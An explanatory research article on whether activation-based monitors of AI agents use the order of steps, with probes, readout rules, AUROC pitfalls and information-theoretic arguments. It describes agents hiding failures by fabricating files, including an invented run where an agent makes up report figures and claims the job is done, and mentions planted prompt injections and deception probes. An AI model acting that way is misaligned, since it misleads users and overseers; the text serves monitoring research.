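# Do activation monitors for AI agents use the order of steps, or only statistics of single steps?

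## Agents, activations and monitors: the background

An activation monitor is a small program that reads a language model's internal numbers as the model works and turns them into a warning score. Developers use such monitors to look for misuse, deception and other behaviour that may be hard to see in the model's written output, or that shows up there too late. Early versions scored one prompt or one answer at a time. Many language models now work as agents over a long run of steps, and researchers describe some newer monitors as reading the whole run. It is less clear whether those monitors use the order of the steps or would give the same steps the same score in any order.

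### An agent and its trajectory

An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a file system, a search engine or a mail account. The model writes out its reasoning and then a command. Software around the model runs the command and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there. Each cycle of reasoning, action and result is a step. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026), a paper on steering agents, uses the same definition. A trajectory is the full sequence of steps on one task, from the user's first instruction to the agent's last action.

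Agents often run into obstacles, and how they respond is a fair test of their honesty. In *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave an agent tasks that lacked something essential, such as a working download tool or the file the user had asked about. The agent admits the problem in half of their 2,000 trajectories and covers it up in the other half, for instance by fabricating the file. The table below shows an invented run of the same kind, in which a user has asked for a one-page summary of a company's third-quarter report. The last column gives made-up warning scores between 0 and 1.

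| Step | What the agent does | What comes back | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the files in its folder | No report there | 0.05 |
| 2 | Searches the company's website | A link to the report | 0.10 |
| 3 | Tries to download the report | An error: the tool does not work | 0.20 |
| 4 | Opens last year's report, reasoning that its figures could serve as a model | The old report | 0.35 |
| 5 | Saves a "third-quarter report" with invented figures | Confirmation | 0.90 |
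| 6 | Summarises that file and reports that the job is done | Nothing further | 0.80 |

Read alone, step 6 is a competent summary of a file. It is dishonest only because of what happened at steps 3 and 5.

SecurityBrief New Zealand reported in March 2026 that an OpenAI monitor had covered tens of millions of internal coding trajectories in five months. The monitor reads the text of trajectories, not activations. About 1,000 conversations set off an alert of moderate severity, many of them deliberate tests inside the company, and no real conversation set off an alert of the highest severity. If those alerts are any guide, seriously bad trajectories are rare, and nearly all the trajectories a monitor checks are harmless.

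### From activations to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for the token, and this vector is called an activation. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a step of 500 tokens produces 16,000 activations. People can rarely interpret the individual numbers, but a simple classifier can often detect a pattern across the whole vector.

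The simplest classifier for the purpose is a linear probe. It takes the activation h of one token at one layer, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1 with the logistic function σ:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a total of 3 gives about 0.95, and a total of −3 gives about 0.05. Training adjusts the weights w to make the scores match the labels on a set of examples, such as honest and deceptive answers, as closely as possible. The weights w form a direction in the space of activations, and the score rises as the activation moves along it.

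A probe adds very little computation because it uses activations the model has to compute anyway. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their best probes performed about as well as full language models used as classifiers, with less than a ten-thousandth of the computation. Their employer, Google DeepMind, drew on this work when it added probes to Gemini, Google's language model, to detect cyber misuse.

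A probe gives one score per token, but an operator usually needs one per trajectory. The readout is the rule that turns many scores into one. The choice between a mean and a maximum matters more as trajectories get longer. The run in the table has a mean step score of 0.40 and a maximum of 0.90. Adding 54 harmless steps that each score 0.05 would lower the mean to 0.085 and leave the maximum unchanged. Kramár and colleagues built one of their readouts around maxima to avoid this dilution. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) lists several other readouts, including the score of the last token, weighted averages, and the maximum of a rolling average. More elaborate monitors use a small recurrent or attention network as the readout.

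Some researchers average the activations first, which reduces a trajectory of any length to a single vector, and then score that vector. Li and colleagues do this with a classifier more complex than a linear probe, averaging over the tokens of each step and then over the steps. For a linear probe, scoring the average activation gives the same result as averaging the scores, provided the scores are averaged before the logistic function is applied, because the mean of w · h + b equals w · h̄ + b, where h̄ is the mean activation.

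### Ranking and raising alarms

Researchers usually sum up a monitor's quality in its AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The meaning is simpler than the name. Pick one bad case and one harmless case at random. The AUROC is the probability that the bad one has the higher score, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ P(S⁺ = S⁻)

Here S⁺ is the score of the bad case and S⁻ is the score of the harmless one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. An operator also has to choose a threshold to act on the scores. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that score above the threshold, and the detection rate is the share of bad cases that do.

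The current deception monitors build on *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained probes on simple examples of honest and dishonest answers, then tested them on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in harder settings, such as concealing insider trading, where they reached AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat, the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive answers. The researchers still judged it insufficient as a robust defence, and noted that it sometimes flagged text that was about deception but not intended to deceive.

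A high AUROC does not guarantee good detection at a low false positive rate. Suppose six of 100 harmless trajectories score above every bad one, and the other 94 score below every bad one. The AUROC is 0.94. But an operator who tolerates at most five false alarms per 100 harmless trajectories must set the threshold at or above the sixth-highest harmless score. Every bad trajectory scores below that, so the monitor detects none of them.

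*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports a very similar case, in which a monitor predicted whether an agent would carry out an attacker's instructions planted in a tool result. The monitor used the agent's mean activation just after the agent had taken in that result. Its AUROC was 0.92, but at the threshold meant to hold false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instructions.

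Gao's standard was hard to meet because the 5% false-alarm rate applied to a whole case, which consisted of ten attempts at the same task. Agent monitoring normally involves repeated checks, and the chance of a false alarm grows with each one. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, over ten checks and 64% over twenty. Scores of neighbouring steps are unlikely to be independent, so the real figure will differ, but any monitor that flags a trajectory as soon as one step crosses the threshold has a similar problem.

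Rarity makes it worse. If a share π of all trajectories is bad, the share of alarms that are correct, which statisticians call precision, is

precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

where TPR is the detection rate and FPR the false positive rate. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, worked this out for detectors that read records of tool calls. Those are not activation monitors, but the arithmetic carries over. One detector had a respectable AUROC of 0.879. With attacks in 2% of sessions its precision was 0.076, which means about twelve false alerts for every true one. At the scale of OpenAI's internal traffic, a false positive rate of 1% would flag 100,000 harmless trajectories out of every ten million.

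Even a carefully chosen threshold can produce more false positives than intended when the traffic changes. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get round a model's safety training. They set the threshold of one detector, MTK, to flag 5% of harmless prompts from a curated collection. On harmless prompts from real users, the same procedure gave false positive rates between 12% and 27%, depending on the language model. The most important measure of a monitor in use is therefore its detection rate at a low false positive rate, on traffic similar to what it will monitor.

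### Flagging a trajectory and finding the bad step

A monitor may have to decide whether a trajectory contains bad behaviour (flagging) or at which step the behaviour occurs (localisation). A monitor can do the first without being able to do the second. For example, an average over the six steps in the table may well be high enough to trigger an alarm, but the average alone does not show that step 5 raised it.

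A flag may be enough to start with for an auditor who reviews finished sessions, but a system that intervenes while the agent is working needs a score that updates as the session goes on. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a harmful request that the model refuses. The score should rise at the request, fall at the refusal so that the harmless reply can go through, and rise again if the model later complies. A single label for the whole conversation is not enough to test whether a probe does this.

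In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested only whether a probe could locate the fatal mistake, using transcripts that had all ended in a wrong answer. Their linear probe scores the activation at the last token of every step and picks the step with the highest score. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probe found the right step in 48% of the shorter transcripts, which averaged 9 steps, and in 29% of the longer ones, which averaged 29 steps. Prompting the same model to name the step succeeded in at most 14% and 7% of them, respectively. The probe also did much better than blind guessing, but it still missed the mistake in more than half of the transcripts.

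Part of the difficulty is that "where" has several reasonable answers. *StepSafe* (2026), a paper on timely intervention, has annotators distinguish the earliest action that gives a concrete sign of what is coming, the earliest action that is itself unsafe, and the harm. In the invented run, those would plausibly be steps 4, 5 and 6. *OpenClawBench* (2026), a collection of agent trajectories with anomalies, has annotators mark the earliest step at which intervention could still have prevented the problem, even if the symptom appears later. By that rule the right answer may be step 4, so a monitor whose score peaks at step 5 would be wrong, though it would be right if the target were the first unsafe action.

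### Time and layers

Papers on activations use the word "trajectory" for two different things. The activations of a text form a grid, with tokens along one side and layers along the other, and one can trace a path in either direction. Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, keep the directions apart. Write h(t, l) for the activation of token t at layer l. Then

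change over time = ‖h(t, l) − h(t−1, l)‖

change over layers = ‖h(t, l) − h(t, l−1)‖

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector. Other authors are looser. *Hallucination Basins* (2026) uses "trajectory" for one token's path through the layers and also for the succession of final activations over a whole generated text. The jailbreak detector MTK, which Tehabsim and colleagues tested, computes what they call a layer-wise rank trajectory, and it does so for a single prompt.

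Only the token direction corresponds to time in an agent's run. The agent may have run a command or received an error message between one token and a later one. No such event can occur between layer 11 and layer 12, because both belong to one forward pass, the computation that takes a token from the bottom of the model to the top.

Order across a model's layers is easily confused with order over time. *LLM Hallucination Detection* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2025) presents a hallucination detector, HSAD, that uses what the paper calls "hidden layer temporal signals", which run through the layers at a single token position. HSAD samples four vectors in every layer at that position, preferably the end of the answer, and lines them up from the bottom layer to the top. For Llama-3.1-8B, this gives a signal of 128 points in each of 4,096 dimensions. HSAD then applies the Fourier transform, the standard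 method for splitting a signal into frequencies, to describe how the values swing from layer to layer.

HSAD performed better than a variant that replaced the Fourier transform with the maximum of each dimension. The transform runs across layers, whose order is the same in every forward pass, and HSAD does not compare one moment of the text with another, so this result does not show that temporal order helps. Taking the maximum also discards information other than order. HSAD may still be a good detector of hallucinations.

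The order of an agent's steps can change what they mean. Inventing figures after a failed download is a cover-up, but the same figures might have been a harmless placeholder if the real report had arrived afterwards. A monitor can process all six steps of the run without using their order. One way to test this is to shuffle the steps and see whether the monitor's score changes.

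## What it means for a monitor to use order

A monitor ignores order if no rearrangement of a trajectory's steps can change its score. Mathematicians call this property permutation invariance. Write a trajectory of n steps as x₁, …, xₙ, where each x may be an event label, a step score or an activation. A function f is permutation-invariant if

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = f(x_π(1), …, x_π(n))

for every trajectory and every permutation π of the numbers 1 to n. The six steps of the invented run can stand in 720 different orders, and the mean and maximum scores are the same in all of them. The maximum of a rolling average over two steps behaves differently. It is 0.85 in the original order, where the two highest scores are neighbours, but 0.475 if the steps come in the order 5, 1, 6, 2, 4, 3. One such change is enough to make a readout order-sensitive.

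Reordering the steps doesn't change the bag, which records which steps occurred and how many times each one did. Bloem-Reddy and Teh (2019), in *Probabilistic symmetries and invariant neural networks*, call it the empirical measure. Means, maxima, variances and counts depend only on the bag, and much more complex functions can too. Zaheer and colleagues proved in *Deep Sets* (2017) that, when the possible elements are countable, every permutation-invariant function has the form ρ(φ(x₁) + … + φ(xₙ)). Such a function applies φ to each element, adds the results and applies ρ to the sum. Both φ and ρ can be deep neural networks, so even a large, complex monitor can give the same output whatever the order of the steps.

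### How much order can add

Let Y be the label (bad or harmless), T the ordered trajectory and B the bag of the same steps. The mutual information I(Y; T) is the number of bits by which knowing T reduces uncertainty about Y. Since T determines B, the chain rule of information theory gives

I(Y; T) = I(Y; B) + I(Y; T | B)

The term I(Y; B) is the most an ideal monitor that ignores order could learn about the label. This includes any information in the trajectory's length, because the bag determines the number of steps. The term I(Y; T | B) is the information order adds once we know exactly which steps occurred. It is never negative, and is zero exactly when the label is independent of the order given the bag. Bloem-Reddy and Teh make this independence part of their definition of an "adequate" statistic, one that keeps everything relevant to a prediction.

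The equation holds for any data, so it cannot show that order is useful. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Trajectories Matters*, give the same caution about image models, where they separate the evidence in a model's final layer from the evidence in the path through the earlier layers. Adding a score for the path to a detector of unfamiliar images lowered its false positive rate in 131 of 152 comparisons. But a path has more states than its endpoint, as well as an order. The average improvement was between 4.3 and 8.8 percentage points for three detectors that used only the final layer, and 2.7 points for one that already pooled several layers, so some of the benefit probably came from the extra states. Similarly, when a monitor of whole trajectories outperforms a monitor of last steps, the improvement could come from the extra steps, their order, or both.

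### The secret and the email

Suppose an agent's log contains only two kinds of event, reading a secret file and sending an email. An agent that reads the file and then sends an email may have leaked the secret, but one that sends the email first cannot have leaked it in that email. Both sessions contain one read and one email, so every order-blind statistic is the same for both. If half the sessions are of each kind and the label is "possible leak", then I(Y; B) = 0 and I(Y; T | B) = 1 bit. No order-blind monitor can exceed an AUROC of 0.5, while a monitor that checks which event came first can reach 1.

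Most collections of trajectories would be a mixture, and there a good AUROC can hide the problem. Take four kinds of session in equal numbers:

| Session | Label |
|---|---|
| Reads the secret, then sends an email | Bad |
| Sends an email, then reads the secret | Harmless |
| Wipes the backups, then sends an email | Bad |
| Sends two emails | Harmless |

The bag now supplies half a bit of information, and order supplies the other half. The best order-blind monitor gives the wiped backups the highest score and the two emails the lowest. Both sessions with a secret get the same score in between. This monitor's AUROC is 0.875, but with no false positives it detects only the wiped backups, which are half the bad sessions. To detect the leaks as well, the operator would have to accept a false positive rate of 50%.

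The example uses bare event labels because the activations at the email step may contain information about the file the agent has read. The text of a real email can also reveal what the agent read. The safety rubric in *SCOUT* (2026), a paper on agents that operate computers, treats it as a violation if an agent reads passwords or personal documents and then puts them in an email. If the password appears in the message, a monitor may be able to flag the violation from the email alone. Order matters more when the log omits the contents or the agent has disguised them.

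Some rules for agents specify the order of steps. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, studied a customer-service agent that must confirm a user's identity before doing anything else. In one test, a user asked to return a camera, and the agent immediately looked up the order and disclosed its details. Detecting this violation may not require knowing the order of steps, though. If the agent never confirms the user's identity, a monitor can detect that the step is missing without knowing the order of the others. The monitor needs the order if the agent does confirm the user's identity, but only after taking other steps.

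### When a single step decides the label

For many labels order adds nothing. Under the labelling rule in *AgentSafeEvo* (2026), any one unsafe behaviour makes the whole trajectory unsafe, and later recovery does not change that. The instructions for an automated judge in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) follow the same pattern: any safety violation is enough. If yᵢ is 1 for an unsafe step and 0 for a safe one, the label is

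Y = max(y₁, …, yₙ)

which is permutation-invariant. If an agent posts a customer's password on a public website, it does not matter whether it listed its files before or after. As long as each yᵢ depends only on its own step, I(Y; T | B) is zero, and a maximum over good step scores is all the monitor needs.

That condition can fail even under the same rule. *AgentSafeEvo* also tells its judge not to assess a calculation or lookup only in isolation, because a harmless operation becomes unsafe when it supplies something needed for a stated harmful purpose. The maximum still does not depend on the order of the yᵢ, but each yᵢ may now depend on other steps, and possibly on their order.

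How much order matters depends on the question, as experiments with video show. *Moment-Video* (2026) tests models on questions about short events in videos and compares results for ordered and shuffled frames. For one model, Qwen 3.6-27B, shuffling barely changed accuracy on whether an event was visible (29.6% against 28.9%). Accuracy at describing events fell from 34.7% to 26.3%, and at counting them from 21.4% to 11.0%. Counting can depend on order because an event can last for several frames, and without their order it is hard to distinguish one long event from two short ones. A monitor that ignored order would have the same difficulty counting an agent's failed attempts if one attempt could span several steps.

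### Three separate questions

Claims that a monitor "uses the trajectory" can mix up three questions:

- Does order carry information about the label?
- Can this monitor respond to order?
- Does responding to order improve detection on this data?

The order of steps can carry information that a monitor cannot use. In the secret-and-email sessions, order carries a full bit of information, but a monitor that averages step scores cannot use it.

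A monitor can also be sensitive to order without detecting any more. A readout that uses only the last step's score is order-sensitive, since a shuffle can put a different step last, but it discards all the other scores. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) compares detectors that process system calls (the requests programs make to the operating system) during agent sessions. A detector that kept the order within each window of calls had an average AUROC of 0.553 on unfamiliar data, while two that discarded order had 0.576 and 0.578. The comparison shows that an order-sensitive design doesn't guarantee an improvement, but because all three detectors were close to chance, it reveals little about what order could add to a good detector.

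Even when order carries information and the monitor's design allows it to respond, the monitor may not find the pattern. Mutual information assumes unlimited computing power. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, illustrate the gap with encryption: an encrypted sentence contains as much information about its sentiment as the original, but an ordinary classifier can no longer extract it. They therefore measure the information that a given family of models, V, can use:

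I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here H_V(Y) is the lowest average prediction loss that any model in the family achieves without the input X, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest with it. One can estimate how much usable information order adds by training one model on ordered inputs and another on inputs that are each shuffled at random. Each input needs its own shuffle because applying the same rearrangement to all of them would preserve the order information. Ethayarajh and colleagues did this with BERT, a small language model, on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from the other. Shuffling the words left 92–95% of the usable information, depending on which answer was correct. Word order therefore added little usable information for that model and dataset, although changing it can reverse a sentence's meaning.

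Earlier researchers had gone further and concluded that leading models did not use word order on GLUE, a set of language tasks. *Rissanen Data Analysis* (2021) attributes the disagreement to a difference in what was measured. The earlier work tested how shuffling text affected models that had not been trained on shuffled text. *Rissanen Data Analysis* estimates how useful word order is in the data by measuring how compactly a model can encode the correct labels given the text. Word order helped on every task. On MNLI, a more varied relative of SNLI, it shortened the encoding from 75% to 50% of the length the labels would need without any text. On a test of grammatical acceptability, the text did not help at all when its word order was removed.

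### Between a bag and a full sequence

A monitor may use one kind of information about the order of steps and miss the others. The table gives a clue of each kind from the invented run.

| Grade | What it adds to the bag | Clue in the invented run |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Roughly where each step falls | The claim that the job is done comes at the end |
| Neighbouring pairs | Which step directly follows which | The agent opens last year's report right after the download fails |
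| Local windows | The order within a few consecutive steps | The agent invents the figures two steps after the download fails |
| Long-range order | The order of steps any distance apart | The agent finds no report at step 1 but summarises one at step 6 |

A monitor can detect attacks better by using each step's position, even if it ignores how steps relate to each other. If every attack in a test collection comes near the end of its trajectory, giving more weight to late steps will improve detection on that collection, but the improvement may disappear on trajectories where the attack comes early.

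The step from a bag to neighbouring pairs has an exact form in probability theory. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, use it to classify the artificial sequences on which they train small models. In the simplest class, the probability of a sequence depends only on how often each element occurs. In the next, it depends on the first element and the transition counts

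N(a, b) = the number of times b comes directly after a

and higher classes use longer windows. The first element and the transition counts together, call them P, determine the bag, so the value of order splits once more:

I(Y; T | B) = I(Y; P | B) + I(Y; T | P)

Pairs of adjacent steps miss the last term, which can be the part that matters. Let R stand for reading the secret, E for the email and L for listing files. The sessions L R L E L and L E L R L both start with L and contain the pairs LR, RL, LE and EL once each, so no statistic built from the first step and the pairs can separate them. Windows of three steps can, because only the first session, the possible leak, contains R L E. But if the agent lists its files twice each time instead of once, windows of three also fail, and the monitor needs windows of four.

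A monitor can also track order by storing a record of earlier steps instead of reading a longer window. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider describes a monitor for the rule that a program may not send messages after reading a file. It has two states, "no file read" and "file read". The first read moves it permanently into the second state, where it rejects any attempt to send. This takes one bit of memory, however many steps separate the read from the message. The difficulty for a learned monitor is learning what that bit should record.

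A security detector in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) raises an alert when an event is not among the ten most likely to follow the two events before it. This catches unusual sequences but produces many alerts, and it can miss a suspicious pair of events separated by enough routine activity. The detector uses the order of events but not their timing, so changing only the intervals between events does not change its score. Other monitors may use timing without order.

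How much each grade of order helps depends on the task. In *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, O'Connor and Andreas (2021) measured this for predicting the next word of a Wikipedia article. They gave small language models 512 tokens of earlier text, rearranged it, and trained a new model for each rearrangement so that unfamiliar input would not distort the comparison. For words at least 256 tokens further on, shuffling all the earlier words removed 84% of the usable information the earlier text had added. Shuffling words only within their sentences removed 55%, and shuffling whole sentences removed 14%, so most of the benefit of order was local. The models were small and their task was not monitoring, so these percentages do not carry over to agents. But a step of an agent's work is more like a sentence than a word, so shuffling the tokens of a trajectory may do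 far more damage than shuffling its steps.

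## Why a single activation already carries the earlier steps

A monitor that ignores the order of steps could not detect the leaked secret from event labels alone, but it might from activations. When the model writes the command that sends the email, it has already processed the earlier steps, so its activations at that command can differ depending on whether the agent has read the secret. A probe that scores only the email step may therefore catch an offence that depends on the order of two steps.

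### How earlier tokens enter an activation

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, starts with a vector for each token and updates it layer by layer. Each layer has two stages. In the attention stage, the model compares the token with itself and with every earlier token, gives each of them a weight, and adds a weighted sum of vectors computed from them. In the second stage, a small network (MLP) transforms the result without using any other token. With a single attention unit and no normalisation, one layer is

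a(t, l) = h(t, l) + Σ α(t, j) · v(j, l), summed over all j ≤ t

h(t, l+1) = a(t, l) + MLP(a(t, l))

The model computes v(j, l) from the activation h(j, l), and the weights α(t, j) add up to 1. The condition j ≤ t makes the attention causal. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) uses a very similar formula and points out that an activation can depend only on tokens up to its own position. An early token can also influence a late one indirectly, by affecting a middle token in one layer, which then affects the late one in the next.

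A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so attention would be almost insensitive to token order if nothing else encoded it. Most models make the attention weights depend on the tokens' positions as well as their content. The condition j ≤ t also limits the sum to the current and earlier tokens, which is enough to distinguish the two orders in the email example. When the model processes the email command, the sum includes the secret's tokens only if the agent has already read the secret.

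Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to an email command that follows a reading of the secret and 0.1 to everything else. The maximum score is 0.9 for the leak and 0.1 for the harmless session, so the AUROC is 1. The readout is still order-blind, because permuting the stored scores doesn't change the maximum, although reordering the text and rerunning the model would. The bag of activations therefore shows whether the session leaked, while the bag of event labels contained no information about it. The monitor doesn't need windows of steps either, because the activation at the single step E distinguishes L R L E L from L E L R L and can serve as the one bit of memory in Schneider's monitor.

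With causal attention, activations can depend on earlier steps but not on later ones. In the invented run, the activations at step 5, where the agent makes up the figures, would be the same whether or not the real report arrived at step 7. If it did arrive and the agent replaced the figures, the later activations could reflect the correction, but a maximum that had reached 0.90 would not fall.

### Identical actions, different context

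Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, tested whether a final activation reflects earlier context that the action itself does not reveal. They used 180 pairs of trajectories from TraceSafe, a collection built by turning harmless tool-calling trajectories into unsafe ones. The two trajectories in each pair have byte-identical messages and final actions. They differ only in the schema of the tool the agent calls, which is the description of the tool's inputs given to the model. In one pair, the harmless schema describes a login tool with the parameters "username" and "password". The unsafe schema calls them "u" and "p" and has no descriptions, so the agent passes a password to a tool that no longer identifies which input is secret.

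A monitor that used only the text of the final action would give both members of a pair the same score. Jiao and Anderson measured how often the unsafe member scored higher, counting ties as half, so chance is 0.5. They first tested three guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe, and found that the guards' own outputs were at or below chance. They then took the activation at the last token of each trajectory and averaged the difference between unsafe and safe members to get a direction. When they used position along this direction to rank pairs left out of that calculation, up to 94% were ranked correctly inside the guards and up to 98% inside general-purpose models.

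To test whether the direction merely detected that some schema was worse than usual, Jiao and Anderson made the same edit to a tool the agent never called. At the best layer of Qwen3-4B, the direction ranked the original unsafe trajectory above the harmless one in 98.1% of pairs, but ranked this control above the harmless one in only 54.4%. It ranked the unsafe trajectory above the control in 95.6%. The last activation therefore reflects a relation between two separate parts of the input, the call and the description of the tool it uses.

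This is strong evidence that activations carry context, but the pairs differ in the content of the earlier text, not in the order of the steps. The researchers did not rerun the agents after editing the schemas. "Unsafe" means that the trajectory has the hazard TraceSafe specifies, and no one observed a tool failing because of it.

Their monitor, TACIT, is a classifier based on this finding. A language model processes the finished trajectory, and TACIT takes either the last token's activation or the mean over all tokens, whichever works better in validation. The simplest version applies a linear probe to the result. The language model need not be the agent itself, and one test set contains trajectories from five other agents, including GPT-4o. Neither readout compares one step with another, so any sensitivity to the order of steps must come from the language model that computed the activations.

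Across six test sets, the probe on Qwen3-4B had an average macro-F1 of 80.7, against 62.3 for the best guard. Macro-F1 combines precision and detection rate for each class, then averages the safe and unsafe classes. When Jiao and Anderson left each test set out of training in turn, the probe's lead shrank to 1.5 points (62.6 against 61.1), though a version that combined several layers reached 65.7. On TraceSafe, the source of the matched pairs, leaving the set out of training lowered the probe's score from 77.5 to 41.7, below the roughly 50 expected from random guessing. A probe trained on other kinds of harm can miss the context even when it is easy to read along the right direction.

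### Judging everything so far from one step

If an activation summarises the text before it, a pointwise monitor can also judge whether a process has already gone wrong. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) built a detector on this idea in *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They treated each sentence of a model's written reasoning as a step and used Claude 4.5 to label whether the sentence itself introduces something false or unsupported, and whether the reasoning up to that point has entered a hallucinated state. The two labels can differ, for example when a sentence makes a valid deduction from a fact the model invented earlier, so that the step is sound but the reasoning so far is hallucinated.

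The detector estimates the second label as

c_prefix(t) ≈ g(h_t, c_step(t))

where h_t represents the activations of the current step, c_step is a probe's estimate of the first label, and g is a small predictor. The researchers apply g separately at each step, on the grounds that h_t already encodes the whole prefix. The detector correctly classified 78% of reasoning chains as they unfolded. That figure does not reveal how much came from history, because a sentence in a hallucinated chain may also contain local signs of trouble. Jiao and Anderson's pairs are better evidence on that point because they hold the final action fixed.

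Lu and colleagues also found that adding more history to the input can make a probe worse. One of their baselines averages all activations from the beginning of the reasoning to the current step. For steps of equal length, the average changes by

m_t − m_(t−1) = (h_t − m_(t−1)) / t

so step 20 moves it by only a twentieth of the difference between that step and the earlier average. Their own method averages only within the current step and gives later tokens more weight. For judging individual steps, it raised the AUROC from 0.823 to 0.878 on Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.810 to 0.867 on Qwen2.5-7B. The shorter window did better because each activation in it already had access to the earlier text, and the long average mostly blurred the newest evidence. Even so, on the Llama model, the AUROC fell from about 0.89 in the first third of the reasoning to 0.82 in the last. Lu and colleagues suggest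 that new errors are harder to distinguish once a lot of context has accumulated.

### Why the bag nearly fixes the order

Suppose that different prefixes always produce different activations, a property that mathematicians call injectivity. Each activation then identifies the exact text up to its own token. In a bag of activations from one trajectory, the one that identifies the longest text comes last, and it fixes everything before it. Let B now be the bag of activations instead of event labels, and let H(T | B) be the remaining uncertainty about the ordered trajectory. Then

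I(Y; T | B) ≤ H(T | B) = 0

so order adds no information about the label once the monitor has the bag. The argument fails if the monitor has only the scores. A bag of six numbers between 0 and 1 says little about which came first, even if the activations behind them would have settled it.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that the supposition holds with probability one under certain conditions. The model must use causal attention, have a finite vocabulary and a maximum text length, and consist of real-analytic functions, which are a kind of smooth function. Training must start from weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution and take finitely many steps of gradient descent, the standard training method, with step sizes below 1.

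The proof takes two different texts and treats the squared distance between their last activations as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set of measure zero. The researchers rule out the first case by constructing one set of weights that separates the two texts. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution therefore have probability zero of giving both texts the same last activation, and the researchers show that gradient descent keeps that probability at zero. Someone could still deliberately choose weights that give two texts the same last activation, for instance by giving two words identical starting vectors.

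They also looked for collisions in trained models. Among 100,000 prompts, which make about five billion pairs, no two had the same last activation. The closest pair in the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.62 apart, far above the threshold of 0.000001 for a collision.

A result from privacy research is closer to the situation of an order-blind monitor. Some schemes for running a language model on someone else's computer hide the user's text by scrambling the activations. In *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs*, Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) recovered the original text almost perfectly from three kinds of scrambled activations in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. When only the order is missing, an attacker can run the model on every possible first token and look for a match in the bag of activations. The match reveals the first token, and the attacker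 then tries every possible second token after it, continuing until every activation has been matched.

### Where the argument weakens

Injectivity guarantees that two activations differ, but not by how much. Barbero and colleagues proved that the final activations of certain pairs of texts, such as a text and the same text with its last token repeated, grow arbitrarily close as the texts get longer, if the influence of position fades with distance. In Gemma 7B, the difference between two strings of ones, one of them a single digit longer, came close to the precision limit of the computer's number format at a length of about 50. With varied digits, this happened at greater lengths. These results don't contradict the injectivity theorem, which concerns exact real numbers, or the collision search, which used ordinary web text and code. An agent that repeats the same failed command dozens of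 times produces text more like the strings of ones, so its activations may not preserve the exact number of attempts.

Rounding and length also matter for less contrived text. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) found no collisions in Llama 3 and Qwen models at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but a few at 4 bits. As the context grew, the activations of the pairs of texts that were hardest to separate also moved closer together, relative to the number of tokens in which the texts differed. A monitor that stores compressed activations from long sessions would lose some of the fine detail the argument depends on.

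The larger difficulty is extracting the information. The attack by Thomas and colleagues uses the language model's predictions to try the most likely tokens first, but it still reruns the model for about 100 candidate tokens at each position and takes around two minutes for a 50-token text. A linear probe has the same information, but it performs one multiplication and addition per number in the activation, so it can use only what lies along one direction.

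Usable information, the measure that Ethayarajh and colleagues applied to shuffled sentences, describes this gap. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) introduced the measure and shows that processing data can increase the information a limited classifier can use about a label, as decrypting a message does, even though in ordinary information theory processing can never increase the data's information about the label.

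A language model can connect earlier steps to the current one, so a monitor that reads its activations doesn't have to. Gao proves that if O is everything the model has processed, A is an activation computed from it, and Y is what the monitor is trying to predict, then I(Y; A | O) = 0. A monitor with the full text and unlimited computing power would therefore gain nothing from the activations. In practice, activations are useful because the model may already have worked out that a secret appeared before the current email, and a small probe can read that result without repeating the work. If the monitor's log omits something the model processed, such as the contents of a file, the activations can also provide information that the log lacks.

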